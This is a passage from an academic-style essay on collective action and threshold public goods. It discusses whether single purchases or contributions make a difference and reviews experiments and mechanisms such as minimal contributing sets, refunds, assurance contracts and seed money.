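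Kagan accepts that the third premise can fail. If a shopper knows for certain that exactly 66 other people will buy a chicken today, a 67th purchase harms no bird, and a consequentialist, who judges acts only by their results, has no objection to it. Most forecasts are less exact, so the table models the number of other buyers as a bell curve, with the standard deviation after the ± sign.

| Forecast of other buyers | Chance of causing an order | Expected extra chickens |
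|---|---|---|
| No idea | 4% | 1 |
| 62 ± 10 | 3.7% | 0.92 |
| 62 ± 3 | 0.006% | 0.001 |
| 74 ± 3 | 13% | 3.3 |
| Exactly 66 | 0% | 0 |

Kagan's answer is nearly right when the standard deviation is ten customers. If the adviser can predict sales to within a few customers, buying a chicken will often have almost no expected effect, but on some days its expected effect will be more than three times the average.

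### Buffers in the supply chain

In *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, Budolfson (2018) argues that people often know enough about a market to reject Kagan's estimate. He imagines that Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and a neighbour burns the rest in a stove. If Richard ever sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. For a purchase to have an expected effect of one shirt, it would need a 1 in 5,000 chance of taking sales from 18,000 to 18,001. A customer who knows Richard's sales history should put the chance far lower.

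Budolfson thinks that real supply chains have similar buffers. Unsold meat may become dog food, for example, and ranchers who lease public land tend to graze as many cattle as their permits allow. Even if one purchase raised the price of cattle by a cent, the number of cattle would hardly respond. He concludes that the expected effect of a purchase is closer to zero than to the average effect. He still thinks that people are required to cooperate in many such cases, and that consequentialists can't explain why.

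The T-shirt example shows that the expected effect can differ from the average, but not that it is too small to matter. Suppose a customer gives a 1 percent chance that Richard will sell more than 18,000 shirts this month, which even ten years of steady sales wouldn't rule out. If higher totals are progressively less likely, then by Ord's reasoning about elections, the chance of exactly 18,000 other sales is at least 1 percent divided by the 2,000 higher totals that Richard's stock allows, or 1 in 200,000. Multiplying this by 5,000 extra shirts gives an expected effect of at least 0.025 shirts per purchase.

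In *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, Hedden notes that if a chicken's suffering outweighs the pleasure of eating 100 chickens, even an expected effect of about 0.01 chickens is enough to count against buying one. He also argues that buffers move thresholds further apart without removing them, so a purchase that does cross one may have a larger effect. A shopper who knows that buffers exist still doesn't know where the thresholds are. Although ranchers may ignore a small fall in price this year, lower profits leave them less to spend on next year's herd and discourage others from entering the business.

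Hedden concedes that the expected effect depends on the evidence, so no general argument can prove that it is always large enough. Norcross, who in 2004 made an argument like Kagan's, maintains that even substantially different estimates would justify not buying the meat. The philosopher John Broome also defends the appeal to expected effects and has discussed thresholds in climate change.

To judge whether one purchase of a particular product makes a difference, an adviser needs to know how often a purchase changes production in that market and how large the change is when it happens. Evidence that such changes are rare is not enough, because Kagan agrees that they are.

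### When nobody can feel the difference

Kagan's first premise is harder to defend when the harm is a feeling. He imagines a victim wired to a machine with 1,000 switches, each controlled by a different person. Each switch adds too little current for the victim to notice, but all of them together cause terrible pain. If no switch makes the victim feel any worse, nobody's act triggers the harm, so we can't calculate an act's expected harm by multiplying a large harm by a small chance of triggering it.

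Kagan replies that such a case is impossible. Asked whether they are in pain, the victim will say no when all the switches are off and yes when all are on, so the answer must change at some point. If each state felt exactly like the one before, the victim would keep saying no. Since the answer is a spontaneous report of what the victim feels, Kagan infers that the feeling changes when the answer does, although directly comparing the states just before and after might not reveal this.

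This last step is open to question, because someone who isn't sure whether a faint tingle counts as pain might answer differently on two occasions when it feels the same. Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, maintains that in some cases a single act has no chance of making a difference. Gunnemyr (2024), in *Making a vague difference*, agrees that Nefsky has found serious faults in Kagan's argument but defends its conclusion, arguing that the best theories of vagueness imply a threshold in every such case.

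Hedden's argument doesn't depend on what the victim reports. If each state were exactly as bad as the one before, the last would be exactly as bad as the first, which it plainly isn't. So at least one step must lead to a state that is not exactly as bad as the one before. That state might still not be worse, because two outcomes can be on a par, meaning that neither is better but they are not exactly equal. Some people would say this of two very different careers. A series of such steps could lead from comfort to agony without any one of them making things worse. Hedden accepts that Kagan's premise is false in such cases, but argues that on one attractive theory of how to choose between options on a par, consequentialists can still condemn each person's act.

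The answer is simpler if pain can get worse by an amount too small to notice, as Parfit believes. Suppose pain can be measured on a scale. The effects of the 1,000 switches then add up to the whole pain. Someone who thinks the number of other switches that are on is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 999 should expect their own switch to add exactly a thousandth of the total, whether the pain rises smoothly or in a few jumps. *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013), a blog post replying to Nefsky, similarly treats many tiny differences and a few large ones as much the same in expectation. In Parfit's own version, each torturer's button affects 1,000 victims, so on this view each torturer adds as much pain in total as one victim suffers.

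### Helping without being decisive

Nefsky thinks this line of defence concedes too much, because it assumes that an act can help to bring about a result only if it might make a difference to it. She gives the example of people who vote because they want a candidate to win. They usually don't imagine that the result will depend on their vote, but they still see voting as progress towards the result, and she believes they are right. However, not every causal contribution helps. In her 2017 work, an act can help, roughly, only if the result might still fail to come about partly because too few people act that way. Pouring a pint into a water cart would pass this test if the cart were half empty, but not if it were full.

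Nefsky thinks this can create an obligation, but not one that applies on every occasion. People who can help limit climate change should avoid driving and flying enough of the time, and we can only judge whether they do from their choices over a long period. A drive on one sunny Sunday may therefore be acceptable.

It is hard to see how an adviser would measure this kind of help. Suppose a principal has one free Saturday and could help either of two campaigns. The adviser would want to know where another volunteer is more likely to change the result, or would change it more, which is a question about expected effects.

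Parfit's appeal to groups has a different problem. Nefsky, in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, asks why a torturer whose act makes no difference to the pain should count as part of the group that causes it. Parfit proposed rules for deciding who belongs to such a group, but Nefsky reports that he later admitted the rules left out the acts he wanted to condemn.

Richard Tuck, a historian of political thought, argued in *Free Riding* (2008) that a person can rationally want to be among those who bring a result about, even when more people contribute than are needed. Suppose a petition needs 100 signatures and gets 130. No single signature was decisive, because the petition would still have succeeded with 129. But the first 100 signatures secured the result, and if people signed in random order, each had a 77 percent chance of being among them. A signer who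 wanted to help bring about the result therefore had a good chance of doing so. Katz similarly argues that a purchase can help cause a harm even when far more people are buying than the harm requires.

Tuck's argument is a good reply to the claim that contributing must be irrational when there are already enough contributors. It doesn't show that everyone ought to want to take part, and sometimes taking part does harm. In Parfit's first mining case, an honest adviser would have to tell a fifth person that by stepping onto the platform they would join in saving 100 people but leave ten others to die.

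### Advice for those who care and those who don't

Suppose a principal who cares about chickens asks an adviser whether to buy one to eat. On Kagan's view, the adviser should recommend against it unless there is unusually good evidence about the day's sales. Hedden's view also favours not buying it, unless the evidence makes the expected effect too small to outweigh the pleasure of the meal. On Budolfson's view, the adviser must first look at the supply chain. The honest answer may be that one purchase will almost certainly not affect any birds, but the adviser should add that buying the chicken could be wrong for other reasons.

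Parfit would want the adviser to ask both what the principal's purchase does by itself and whether it is one of a set of purchases that together cause suffering. On Nefsky's view, abstaining may help even if no bird's life depends on it, so the adviser could suggest abstaining often enough over the year without treating every purchase as forbidden. An adviser who followed Tuck would ask whether the principal wants to be one of the people who end factory farming, and would count that as a real aim.

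None of this gives a purely self-interested principal a reason to hold back. Parfit describes commuters who can drive or take the bus. Suppose each extra car delays 1,000 other people by two seconds, or about 33 minutes in total, and driving saves one commuter ten minutes. That commuter should take the bus if they value other people's time at more than 30 percent of their own, but should drive if they value only their own time. This is so even if they agree with Parfit that two-second delays count, because the delays fall on other people. Helping or taking part also gives a self-interested person no reason to hold back, unless they enjoy it. Parfit accepts that commuters who drive are not irrational in self-interested terms, even though they would all get to work sooner if they all took the bus.

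## Naming exactly who must contribute

The four neighbours could avoid most of their trouble with the fallen tree by agreeing the evening before which two of them will move it. Political scientists call such a pair a minimal contributing set, a group with exactly as many contributors as the threshold requires. If nobody else plans to come, each member is necessary.

Suppose each named neighbour goes with probability 0.95 and the other two stay home. A named neighbour is pivotal whenever the other one goes, so going has an expected benefit of 0.95 and a cost of 0.2. An unnamed neighbour would be pivotal only if exactly one of the named pair failed to go, which happens 9.5 percent of the time, too rarely to justify the cost. Each neighbour does best by following the plan if the others do, so the plan is an equilibrium, and one adviser could recommend it to all four.

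Naming raises the pivot probability from at most 0.44 to 0.95, because a named neighbour knows which of the others is coming. In *Provision of Public Goods and the MCS Experimental Paradigm*, Rapoport (1985) worked out the best choice for players who, like this neighbour, believe the others fall into groups with different chances of contributing.

### Groups that chose their own contributors

Van de Kragt, Orbell and Dawes found in *The Minimal Contributing Set as a Solution to Public Goods Problems* (1983) that people can reach this solution by themselves. They gave each of seven strangers $5 and had each choose once, in secret, whether to keep it or give it up. If enough people gave (three in some groups, five in others), all seven received a $10 bonus. Otherwise the givers lost their money. In a successful group, givers therefore ended with $10 and keepers with $15.

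Giving pays in this game only if the pivot probability is above 0.5. When all the others are equally likely to give, it can't exceed 0.33 at either threshold, so a self-interested player with no further information should always keep the money. The groups that couldn't talk did better than this implies, but they still failed 35 percent of the time. Slightly over half of the successful groups collected more gifts than they needed.

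Another 12 groups could talk before choosing. *Selfishness examined* (Caporael, Dawes and colleagues, 1989) reports that all 12 used the time to decide who would give. Most drew lots, the next most common method was asking for volunteers, and one group tried to work out who needed the money most. Ten groups named exactly the required number of contributors, and two named more. Everyone named gave, and all 12 groups earned the bonus.

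In three of the ten groups, someone who was supposed to keep their money gave it anyway. The named members of those groups weren't pivotal, since any one of them could have kept the $5 without losing the bonus. But they had good reason to think they were pivotal, and they had to decide before they could find out.

### Free riding or fear of waste

A player may keep the $5 because they hope to get the bonus at other people's expense, or because they fear losing the $5 in a failed effort. In *Organizing Groups for Collective Action*, Dawes, Orbell and colleagues (1986) removed these motives one at a time. In one version, givers got their money back if the group failed. In another, keepers had to pay their fair share if the group succeeded, so they ended with $10 like everyone else. Caporael and colleagues give the results for groups of seven.

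| Version | Giver's total if the group fails | Keeper's total if it succeeds | Players who gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | $0 | $15 | 51% |
| Money back after failure | $5 | $15 | 58% |
| Fair share after success | $0 | $10 | 87% |

Removing the risk of waste raised giving by seven points, too little for Dawes and colleagues to count as an improvement, while removing the gain from free riding raised it by 36 points. The wish to free-ride therefore mattered much more than the fear of waste in these groups, although Croson and Marks's review found that refunds helped in other threshold games.

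Dawes and colleagues had expected this, because optimism about the other players has opposite effects under the two rules. With a refund, giving gains a player $5 when they are pivotal and loses $5 when enough others give anyway. A player who thinks the refund has persuaded the others therefore has more reason to keep the money. With a fair-share rule, giving loses money only if the group fails, so confidence in the others is a reason to give.

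A fair-share rule needs someone with the power to collect the money. Naming the contributors removes the same temptation without that power, because a named member who keeps the $5 destroys the bonus and so can't end up with $15. Each named member still has to worry that another won't contribute.

### Naming with and without talk

The groups that talked in 1983 also named their contributors, so either the talking or the naming could explain their success. Caporael and colleagues describe a 1986 experiment that separated the two. Groups of nine needed five gifts, with the same $5 and $10 at stake. In some groups, players drew chips from a bag to determine which five could give, and the other four had no decision to make. Some groups could talk but didn't learn how many gifts they needed until afterwards, so they couldn't name exactly enough people. Other groups had only five players and needed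 a gift from each.

| Group | Gave, of those who could | Groups that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Nine players, no names, no talk | 47% | 6 of 10 |
| Nine players, no names, talk | 84% | 10 of 10 |
| Five of nine named by lot, no talk | 84% | 6 of 11 |
| Five of nine named by lot, talk | 100% | 11 of 11 |
| Five players, all needed, no talk | 64% | 0 of 5 |

When members could not talk, naming raised the rate of giving but not the success rate. A group in which nobody was named could succeed even if four members kept their money, but a named group failed if even one named member did. A self-interested named member should give if there is at least a 50 percent chance that the other four will all give. If those four decide independently, each must give with a probability of at least 84 percent. The observed rate was also 84 percent, so on average giving barely broke even.

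In a further version, a named member's bonus depended only on the other four named members, so giving could never earn that member anything. When members could not talk, 28 percent of named members gave, compared with 84 percent when their own gift was necessary. This is good evidence that people respond to being necessary. But when they could talk, 24 of 25 gave, so talk may account for much of the perfect record of the 1983 groups. Members of those groups also rarely cited self-interest, and 70 percent of the givers said they were following the group's decision.

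Caporael and colleagues think that talk makes people identify with their group. In another of their experiments, talk raised giving from 38 to 79 percent when the money went to the giver's own group, but only from 20 to 29 percent when it went to strangers in another room.

Talk alone brought success in all ten groups, but they made between seven and eight gifts on average when five were enough. Only 8 percent of the givers expected to be pivotal. Nearly all the rest thought enough others would give without them, yet the groups' success depended on their gifts. An adviser who confirmed that belief would give a self-interested player a reason to stop. Naming the contributors lets an adviser strengthen a named member's case for giving by telling the truth.

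The groups in which all five players were needed did surprisingly badly. Caporael and colleagues suggest that the players didn't trust one another enough without talking. Only 25 people played this version, but their results show that knowing you are necessary doesn't guarantee success. In *Not efficient but payoff dominant* (2016), Bolle and Spiller found contribution rates of 74 to 93 percent when all four players in a group were needed. Contributing cost 40 percent of the benefit in their game, so a player would break even if each of the others had a 74 percent chance of contributing. The players also had eight rounds to learn what others did. Bolle and Spiller cite another experiment, with groups of two to seven in which everyone was needed, where only 37 to 45 percent contributed without communication.

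### The price of a spare

Even people who intend to keep their word fall ill or miss trains. Suppose a group of nine needs five contributions. Each named member who tries to contribute succeeds with probability 0.95 and gives up nothing if the attempt fails. The group could name a sixth member in case one fails, but this makes each of the six less likely to be pivotal.

| Members named | Chance that each delivers | Chance of success | Pivot probability |
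|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.95 | 77% | 0.81 |
| 6 | 0.95 | 97% | 0.20 |
| 7 | 0.95 | 99.6% | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 95% | 0.96 |

With five names, the chance of success is 0.95⁵, and the probability that a member is pivotal is the chance that the other four all deliver, 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81. With six names, a member is pivotal only if exactly one of the other five fails, and the probability falls to 5 × 0.95⁴ × 0.05 ≈ 0.20. If contributing costs 30 percent of the benefit (c/b = 0.3), a self-interested member should contribute as one of five but withdraw as one of six, as long as the other five are still trying. Self-interested members therefore can't sustain the 97 percent success rate of six names in equilibrium.

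A spare can still help. If one of the six withdraws, each of the other five is again pivotal with probability 0.81, and the group again succeeds 77 percent of the time. If instead all six become slightly less dependable and each delivers with probability 0.914, the pivot probability rises to 0.30, nobody gains by slackening further, and the group succeeds 91 percent of the time. But each member would have to judge correctly how far the others had slackened, and if two quietly drop out, the remaining four can't succeed.

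A little concern for others also solves the problem. A member should stay in as one of six if they value the benefit to each of the other eight at more than about 6 percent of their own. For a purely self-interested group, making the five more dependable is better. If reminders or a lift to the site raised each member's reliability to 0.99, both the chance of success and the pivot probability would rise.

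Longer lists are more fragile because, as van de Kragt and colleagues acknowledge, the risk of somebody behaving unreasonably grows with the group. With reliability at 0.95 and c/b at 0.3, contributing is worthwhile for each member on a list of 24, but not on a list of 25. Even with 24, the group would succeed only 29 percent of the time.

### Finding people who will accept

A person picked by lot may have an unusually high cost and refuse. Battaglini and Palfrey (2024), in *Organizing for Collective Action*, describe a community event that needs help from three of ten members. The event is worth 0.5 to each of the ten, and each member's cost of helping, which only that member knows, is between 0 and 1. Before the draw, even a member with a cost of 1 would agree to it, because a 30 percent chance of bearing that cost is worth accepting for a benefit of 0.5. After being picked, anyone whose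 cost is above 0.5 would do better to refuse.

Battaglini and Palfrey therefore study organisations that can only make recommendations, and that work only if members want to answer honestly and follow those recommendations. In a simple version, the organiser asks who is willing. If too few are, nobody goes and no effort is wasted. Otherwise the organiser randomly picks exactly the required number from the willing. Those picked comply because they know the others will too.

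This still lets people free-ride earlier, by saying they are unwilling to contribute. If all four neighbours enter a draw for the two places at the tree, each contributes 0.1 on average and ends with 0.9. A neighbour who stays out while the other three enter ends with 1. In the symmetric equilibrium, each neighbour enters with probability 0.77, the tree gets moved 96 percent of the time and the average payoff is 0.86. Without a draw, the tree gets moved 91 percent of the time and the average payoff is 0.77. The draw therefore improves both results, but the average payoff is still below the 0.9 they would get if everyone entered.

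The same temptation limits how well naming works in very large groups. When the required number of contributors grows in proportion to the group, the chance of success falls towards zero even with the best organisation of this kind. The fall is much slower than in an unorganised group, where the chance reaches exactly zero at some finite size. Battaglini and Palfrey think such organisations can work with thousands of members, but that societies of tens of millions need a government able to compel people.

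### Who carries the cost

Naming five of seven people leaves the five with $10 each and the other two with $15. The five have reason to accept this because they would have only $5 each if the group failed. Choosing them by lottery also treats everyone equally, since each person's expected payoff before the draw is $11.43. The two keepers could equalise the result afterwards by each giving $3.57 to be shared among the five, but the experimenters ruled out such deals to see what people would do without them.

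It doesn't seem to matter much whether the group chooses the names itself. When the experimenters' bag of chips determined the names and the group could talk, everyone named still gave. But that method was impartial, and none of these experiments tested whether people would comply with a list drawn up by somebody who had left their own name off it.

A lottery can't spread the cost when only one person can do the job. Bolle and Otto (2021), in *The flip side of power*, compare this person, a veto player, to the only electrician in a group building a house. In their experiment with 208 people, each member of a four-player group could spend 20 cents to help provide a good worth 50 cents to every player. The good required three contributions, and in some games one of them had to come from a particular player. About 80 percent of these veto players contributed, and the rate fell only slightly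 when contributing cost them three times as much as it cost the others. They earned significantly less than the other players in their groups.

The model may explain this. In the equilibrium with the highest payoffs when costs are equal, the veto player always contributes and each of the others does so with probability 0.72. The veto player then gains 20.7 cents on average and the others 26.2 cents, because only the other three can sometimes leave the work to one another. In a group without a veto player, everyone would gain 23.9 cents.

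Whether this is exploitation depends partly on what the veto player could have demanded. Bolle and Otto caution that their result may not hold if players can bargain and pay one another beforehand. An honest adviser could tell the only electrician that contributing is worthwhile if the others do their part, and still recommend asking the others to share the costs first. Without bargaining, an electrician who withheld the contribution would lose the house along with everyone else.

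### Advice for a named member

Suppose one of the five named members in the group of nine asks whether the project depends on their contribution. If nobody outside the five will step in, the adviser can truthfully say that the project will fail without it. The adviser should add that success also requires the other four to deliver. If each is 95 percent reliable, there is an 81 percent chance that all four will. With c/b at 0.3, the recommendation to contribute holds as long as each of the four has at least a 74 percent chance of delivering. They must also know who is on the list, since otherwise they have no reason to think they are necessary.

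An adviser serving the whole group might name six people and falsely tell each that they are one of only five. If they all believed it, the group would succeed 97 percent of the time. But each would think their chance of being pivotal was 0.81 when it was 0.20, and a self-interested member would be contributing because of a lie.

If one of the five drops out, it is pointless for the other four to contribute unless somebody takes the empty place. The most useful recommendation from an adviser who learns of this is to look for a replacement.

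The advice to an unnamed member depends more on that person's aims. With five members named, one extra contribution would rescue the project 20 percent of the time. That isn't enough to justify contributing for a self-interested person with c/b at 0.3, but it is for someone who gives the others' benefits more than about 6 percent weight. The adviser should suggest that such a person first find out whether another unnamed member is already standing by, since a second extra contribution would rescue the project only about 3 percent of the time.

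## Refunds, conditional pledges and the order of moves

The organiser of a fundraising drive usually can't name exactly who must give, but can change what each contributor risks. The organiser can promise refunds if the drive fails, or ask people in turn so that each can see what the earlier ones did.

### Money back if the drive fails

Suppose a contractor will move the fallen tree for 0.4, and an organiser asks each of the four neighbours for 0.2. Two payments are again enough, and a clear lane is still worth 1 to each neighbour. Under a provision-point mechanism with a refund, the organiser hires the contractor if the payments cover the cost and otherwise returns them. An, Li and Liu (2017) point out in *Assurance Contracts in Threshold Public Goods Provision with Incomplete Information* that the crowdfunding site Kickstarter uses this rule.

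| Other neighbours who pay | Not paying | Paying, no refund | Paying, refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 or 3 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The refund changes only the first row. As in the experiment by Dawes and colleagues, it removes the fear of waste and leaves the temptation to free-ride. In general, a self-interested player should contribute under a refund rule if

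π × (b − c) > c × Q,

where Q is the probability that at least k others contribute. Without a refund, the right-hand side also includes c times the probability that the drive fails even with the player's help.

| Forecast for each of the others | Expected gain from paying, no refund | Expected gain from paying, refund |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −0.06 | +0.11 |
| 30% | +0.24 | +0.31 |
| 50% | +0.18 | +0.20 |
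| 90% | −0.17 | −0.17 |

A refund makes paying worthwhile at any forecast above zero and below about 69 percent, so even a neighbour who expects little of the others should pay. Without it, the neighbours stay at zero if they start with a forecast below 8 percent. The refund hardly changes the upper equilibrium, where the probability that each neighbour pays rises only from 0.689 to 0.695 and the contractor still comes about 91 percent of the time.

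Comparing the two rules in general, Palfrey and Rosenthal found that every equilibrium in which players randomise without a refund has a counterpart with a refund and more expected contributors. But a refund also adds equilibria in which the drive fails. If the contractor needed three payments, one neighbour paying alone would be an equilibrium, because that neighbour would get the money back and no other neighbour could complete the sum alone.

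### An efficient result and its limits

In their 1987 working paper *Provision of Public Goods*, which became a 1989 article, Bagnoli and Lipman proved a stronger result for people who choose how much to offer. In one of their examples, a streetlight costs 1 and is worth 0.5 to each of three people. Any set of offers that adds up to 1 is an equilibrium if nobody offers more than 0.5. But everyone offering nothing is also an equilibrium, because anyone who funded the streetlight alone would pay 1 for something worth 0.5 to them.

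Bagnoli and Lipman rule out the second kind of equilibrium with two assumptions. The first is that nobody makes an offer if another offer is never worse and sometimes better. This rules out offering the full 0.5, which leaves a person with no gain even if the group builds the light, whereas offering 0.4 leaves a gain of 0.1. The second is that people allow for a small chance that others will make mistakes. A person who offers nothing can then never benefit, because the other two will always offer less than 1 between them. A person who offers 0.4 gets the light if the others offer 0.6, and gets the money back if they don't. In every equilibrium that remains, the group builds the light whenever it is worth more than it costs, and pays exactly that cost.

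This proof assumes that everyone knows what the light is worth to everyone else. An and colleagues describe an equilibrium for two people who know only their own values, each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, when the light costs 1. Anyone who values the light at more than a third offers a sixth plus half of their value. Their combined value covers the cost half of the time, but they build the light only 22 percent of the time. Two people who each value it at 0.6 offer about 0.47 each and fall short, although the light is worth 1.2 to them together. They hold back because each hopes to pay less for the light, not because they fear losing their money, which would be refunded.

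*The Effects of Seed Money and Refunds on Charitable Giving* (List and Lucking-Reiley, 2002) reports that a 1991 laboratory experiment by Bagnoli and McKee confirmed the prediction for a single good. In *Voluntary provision of public goods*, Bagnoli, Ben-David and McKee (1992) let groups of five buy up to four units, one after another, at 50 tokens each, and refunded contributions in the round that fell short. The first three units were worth 100, 90 and 80 tokens to the group, and the fourth exactly 50. When the experimenters reshuffled the groups between periods, players bought three units in only 38 of 79 attempts. Bagnoli and colleagues advise against relying on the mechanism to decide quantity. They also describe a 1985 drive in which the New Democratic Party in Manitoba, Canada, asked its larger donors for $250,000 and promised refunds if it fell short. It received $251,300, though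 one successful campaign is weak evidence.

Refunds have generally raised contributions in other experiments, but sometimes only slightly. In *No Refund, No Problem* (2025), almost every group reached the threshold with or without a refund. Automatic refunds raised contributions only weakly, and refunds that players could choose afterwards did relatively poorly. Contributions in this game earned a return even when the group missed the threshold, so players had less to lose by contributing.

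A refund after failure also doesn't help people who give more than the project turns out to need. Li (2015), in *Private Provision of Public Goods*, tested a rule that sets a single price after everyone has made an offer. People who offered more than that price pay only the price, and everyone else pays their full offer. In the laboratory, this rule generally raised more money and succeeded more often than the standard refund rule.

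### Paying people when the drive fails

In 1998, the economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed a dominant assurance contract, under which the organiser pays contributors a bonus if the drive fails. Suppose the neighbours' organiser adds a bonus of 0.05 to the refund. A neighbour who pledges alone now gains 0.05. If the drive were going to fail, anyone who hadn't pledged would gain by pledging, so certain failure is no longer an equilibrium.

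Yet a neighbour who expects two others to pledge should still stay out, since staying out yields 1 and pledging yields 0.8. Pledging is dominant only if the organiser needs a pledge from everyone who receives the offer. If the organiser approaches just two neighbours and needs both, each gains 0.05 by pledging when the other refuses and 0.8 when the other accepts. An adviser could then recommend pledging without predicting what the other neighbour will do. Both neighbours are necessary, as on a list of named contributors, but a doubtful one no longer needs reassurance that the other will pledge.

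The size of the bonus matters when people's values are private. An and colleagues consider two people, a project that costs 1, and a bonus equal to the smallest pledge that qualifies for it. If that pledge is 0.4, they find an equilibrium in which both people pledge exactly 0.4, the project always fails, and the organiser pays out 0.8 in bonuses. With a qualifying pledge of 0.5, the chance of success is 50 percent, compared with 22 percent under a simple refund.

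But some of those extra successes are wasteful. In the equilibrium with a qualifying pledge of 0.5, everyone who values the project at more than about 0.29 pledges, so two people who each value it at 0.3 would together pay 1 for a project worth 0.6 to them combined. They would pledge partly in the hope of collecting the bonus. An organiser with no stake in the project would also lose about 0.21 on average.

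In *Donation-Based Crowdfunding with Refund Bonuses*, Cason and Zubrickas (2019) tested bonuses proportional to each person's pledge on a laboratory crowdfunding platform. The bonuses substantially increased the share of projects that raised enough money. In their model, the organiser of a valuable enough project never has to pay a bonus in equilibrium, but contributors must believe that the organiser could pay one.

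### Treaties that wait for enough members

Governments can make a promise conditional in the same way. The Paris Agreement on climate change could take effect only after at least 55 parties, accounting for at least 55 percent of global greenhouse gas emissions, had joined. It took effect in November 2016. If too few others had followed, a government that joined early would have had no obligations under the treaty, although nobody would have refunded what it had already spent on cutting emissions.

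The emissions condition prevented 55 small countries from bringing the treaty into force by themselves. But no party produced more than 45 percent of emissions, so none could block it alone, and a country could stay out and still benefit from what the members did. Members could also set their own targets and later withdraw. The rule therefore protected early members from being bound almost alone, but did little to prevent free riding.

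A treaty deters free riding better if it takes effect only when every member joins. Suppose five countries agree to cut emissions only if all five join. None of them can then refuse and still benefit from the others' cuts, but a single refusal, even a mistaken one, prevents all the cuts. An AI company that offers to hold back only if all its rivals do faces the same trade-off.

### Asking people one at a time

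Suppose five players need three contributions, with b = 1, c = 0.2 and no refund. They decide one after another, each choice is final, and everyone sees the earlier choices. We can solve such a game by reasoning backwards from the last player.

Player 5 contributes only if exactly one contribution is missing. Player 4 knows this, and so contributes if two are missing, because player 5 will then supply the last one. If only one is missing, player 4 refuses and leaves it to player 5. By the same reasoning, player 3 contributes if all three are missing and otherwise refuses. Players 1 and 2 can therefore both refuse, knowing that the last three will contribute.

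The general rule is to contribute only when the number of contributions still needed equals the number of players left, including oneself. The first two players therefore don't contribute and end with 1. The last three contribute, each certain to be pivotal, and end with 0.8. The group always succeeds and averages 0.88. If the five players decided at the same time, they would succeed 91 percent of the time and average 0.75 in their best symmetric equilibrium.

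The group does well, but early players use their position to leave the contributing to others. In the economist Hal Varian's 1994 model, people contribute less in total when they move in sequence than when they move simultaneously, because the first mover can free-ride on the rest (Anwar and Georgalos, 2024, *Position Uncertainty in a Sequential Public Goods Game*). In a two-person experiment, Gächter, Nosenzo and colleagues (2009, *Sequential versus simultaneous contributions to public goods*) found that moving in sequence lowered total contributions for one set of payoffs.

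A threshold limits this damage, since later players will make up for early refusals as long as enough players remain. But the refusal has to be final, because if player 1 could move again after player 5, the others could refuse and leave player 1 to supply the last contribution.

Anwar and Georgalos report that most threshold experiments found sequential choices significantly more effective than simultaneous ones. In a 1990 experiment, Ido Erev and Amnon Rapoport put people in groups of five and had each person make a single decision. In one version, 75 people knew their place in the order and saw every earlier choice. Another 60 learned only how many people before them had contributed, and another 60 learned only how many had refused. Anwar and Georgalos say this information dramatically affected contributions.

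Suppose three of five players must contribute. A player who learns that two have refused knows that the other three are all necessary, whatever their place in the order of moves. If the player learns instead that two have contributed, they know that one more contribution is needed, but not whether anyone else is left to make it.

Gronberg, Coats and Grosskopf (2009), in *Simultaneous versus sequential public good provision and the role of refunds*, tested the order of moves and refunds together in groups of four. Under the same refund rule, groups achieved more of the possible gains when members chose in sequence than when they chose simultaneously. A full refund helped when they chose simultaneously. In theory, a refund should matter less when members choose in sequence, because players who can see that enough others will follow have little reason to fear that their contributions will be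 wasted.

In practice, later players may fail to contribute when they should. Suppose each fails 10 percent of the time. If player 1 refuses, the group succeeds only when players 3, 4 and 5 all contribute, which happens 73 percent of the time. If player 1 contributes, the group needs only players 4 and 5, and succeeds 81 percent of the time. The difference is worth about 0.08 to player 1, less than the 0.2 cost of contributing. But it is worth 0.24 if player 1 gives the other four players' payoffs half the weight of its own, so player 1 should then contribute. If the later players were perfectly reliable, contributing early would only save one of them the 0.2 cost.

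### Contributing in stages and seed money

People can also pay for a good in several instalments. Anat Admati and Motty Perry showed in 1991 that this can be inefficient. Anwar, Bruno and SenGupta note in *A Group Public Goods Game with Position Uncertainty* (2022) that Admati and Perry also showed that a full refund makes the outcome of a sequential threshold game efficient.

An example shows why the refund helps. Two people want a shared workshop that costs 1,500 euros and is worth 1,000 to each. Suppose one pays 700 and can't get it back. Either of them would now gain by paying the remaining 800, so the second person can wait and hope the first pays it. The first person may never start because they foresee this. If the 700 is refundable, the first person would rather take it back than pay 1,500 in total for something worth 1,000. The second person can no longer expect the first to finish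 alone, and should pay the 800.

Giving in small steps may still help people who don't trust one another. Kurzban et al. (2001) suggest that many players want the best result for the group but won't risk giving much more than the others, so they begin with moderate contributions.

Seed money is a large early payment that the organiser announces before asking the public. James Andreoni's 1998 theory explains how it can remove the equilibrium in which nobody gives. In the streetlight example, nobody would pay the full cost of 1 alone for a light worth 0.5 to them. If a donor first puts in 0.6, any one of the three would pay the missing 0.4 alone rather than go without the light.

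List and Lucking-Reiley tested both seed money and refunds in a real campaign for an environmental policy centre at the University of Central Florida. In late 1999, they wrote to 3,000 households with incomes above $70,000 and a record of giving to charity. They randomly divided the households into six groups of 500 and asked each group to complete the funding of a separate $3,000 computer.

| Already raised | Still needed | Refund | Donors | Average gift | Total given |
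|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $2,700 | No | 17 | $11.88 | $202 |
| 10% | $2,700 | Yes | 20 | $18.95 | $379 |
| 33% | $2,000 | No | 33 | $24.39 | $805 |
| 33% | $2,000 | Yes | 31 | $27.84 | $863 |
| 67% | $1,000 | No | 42 | $35.36 | $1,485 |
| 67% | $1,000 | Yes | 40 | $44.38 | $1,775 |

Raising the seed money from 10 to 67 percent multiplied total giving by 5.6, with clearly significant increases in both the number of donors and the size of gifts. The refund raised the total by 21 percent but didn't affect how many people gave. One gift of $250, when no other exceeded $100, accounts for nearly half of that increase. The test of the refund was also mild, because households without one learned that the centre would spend their money on other expenses if the drive failed, so their gifts wouldn't have been entirely wasted.

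The effect of the seed money is consistent with Andreoni's theory, but the theory may not explain it. Even the best-funded groups still needed $1,000, four times the largest gift, so probably no donor would have closed the gap alone. Another explanation, which Anwar and Georgalos attribute to a model by Lise Vesterlund, is that announcing earlier gifts helps a worthwhile organisation show its quality.

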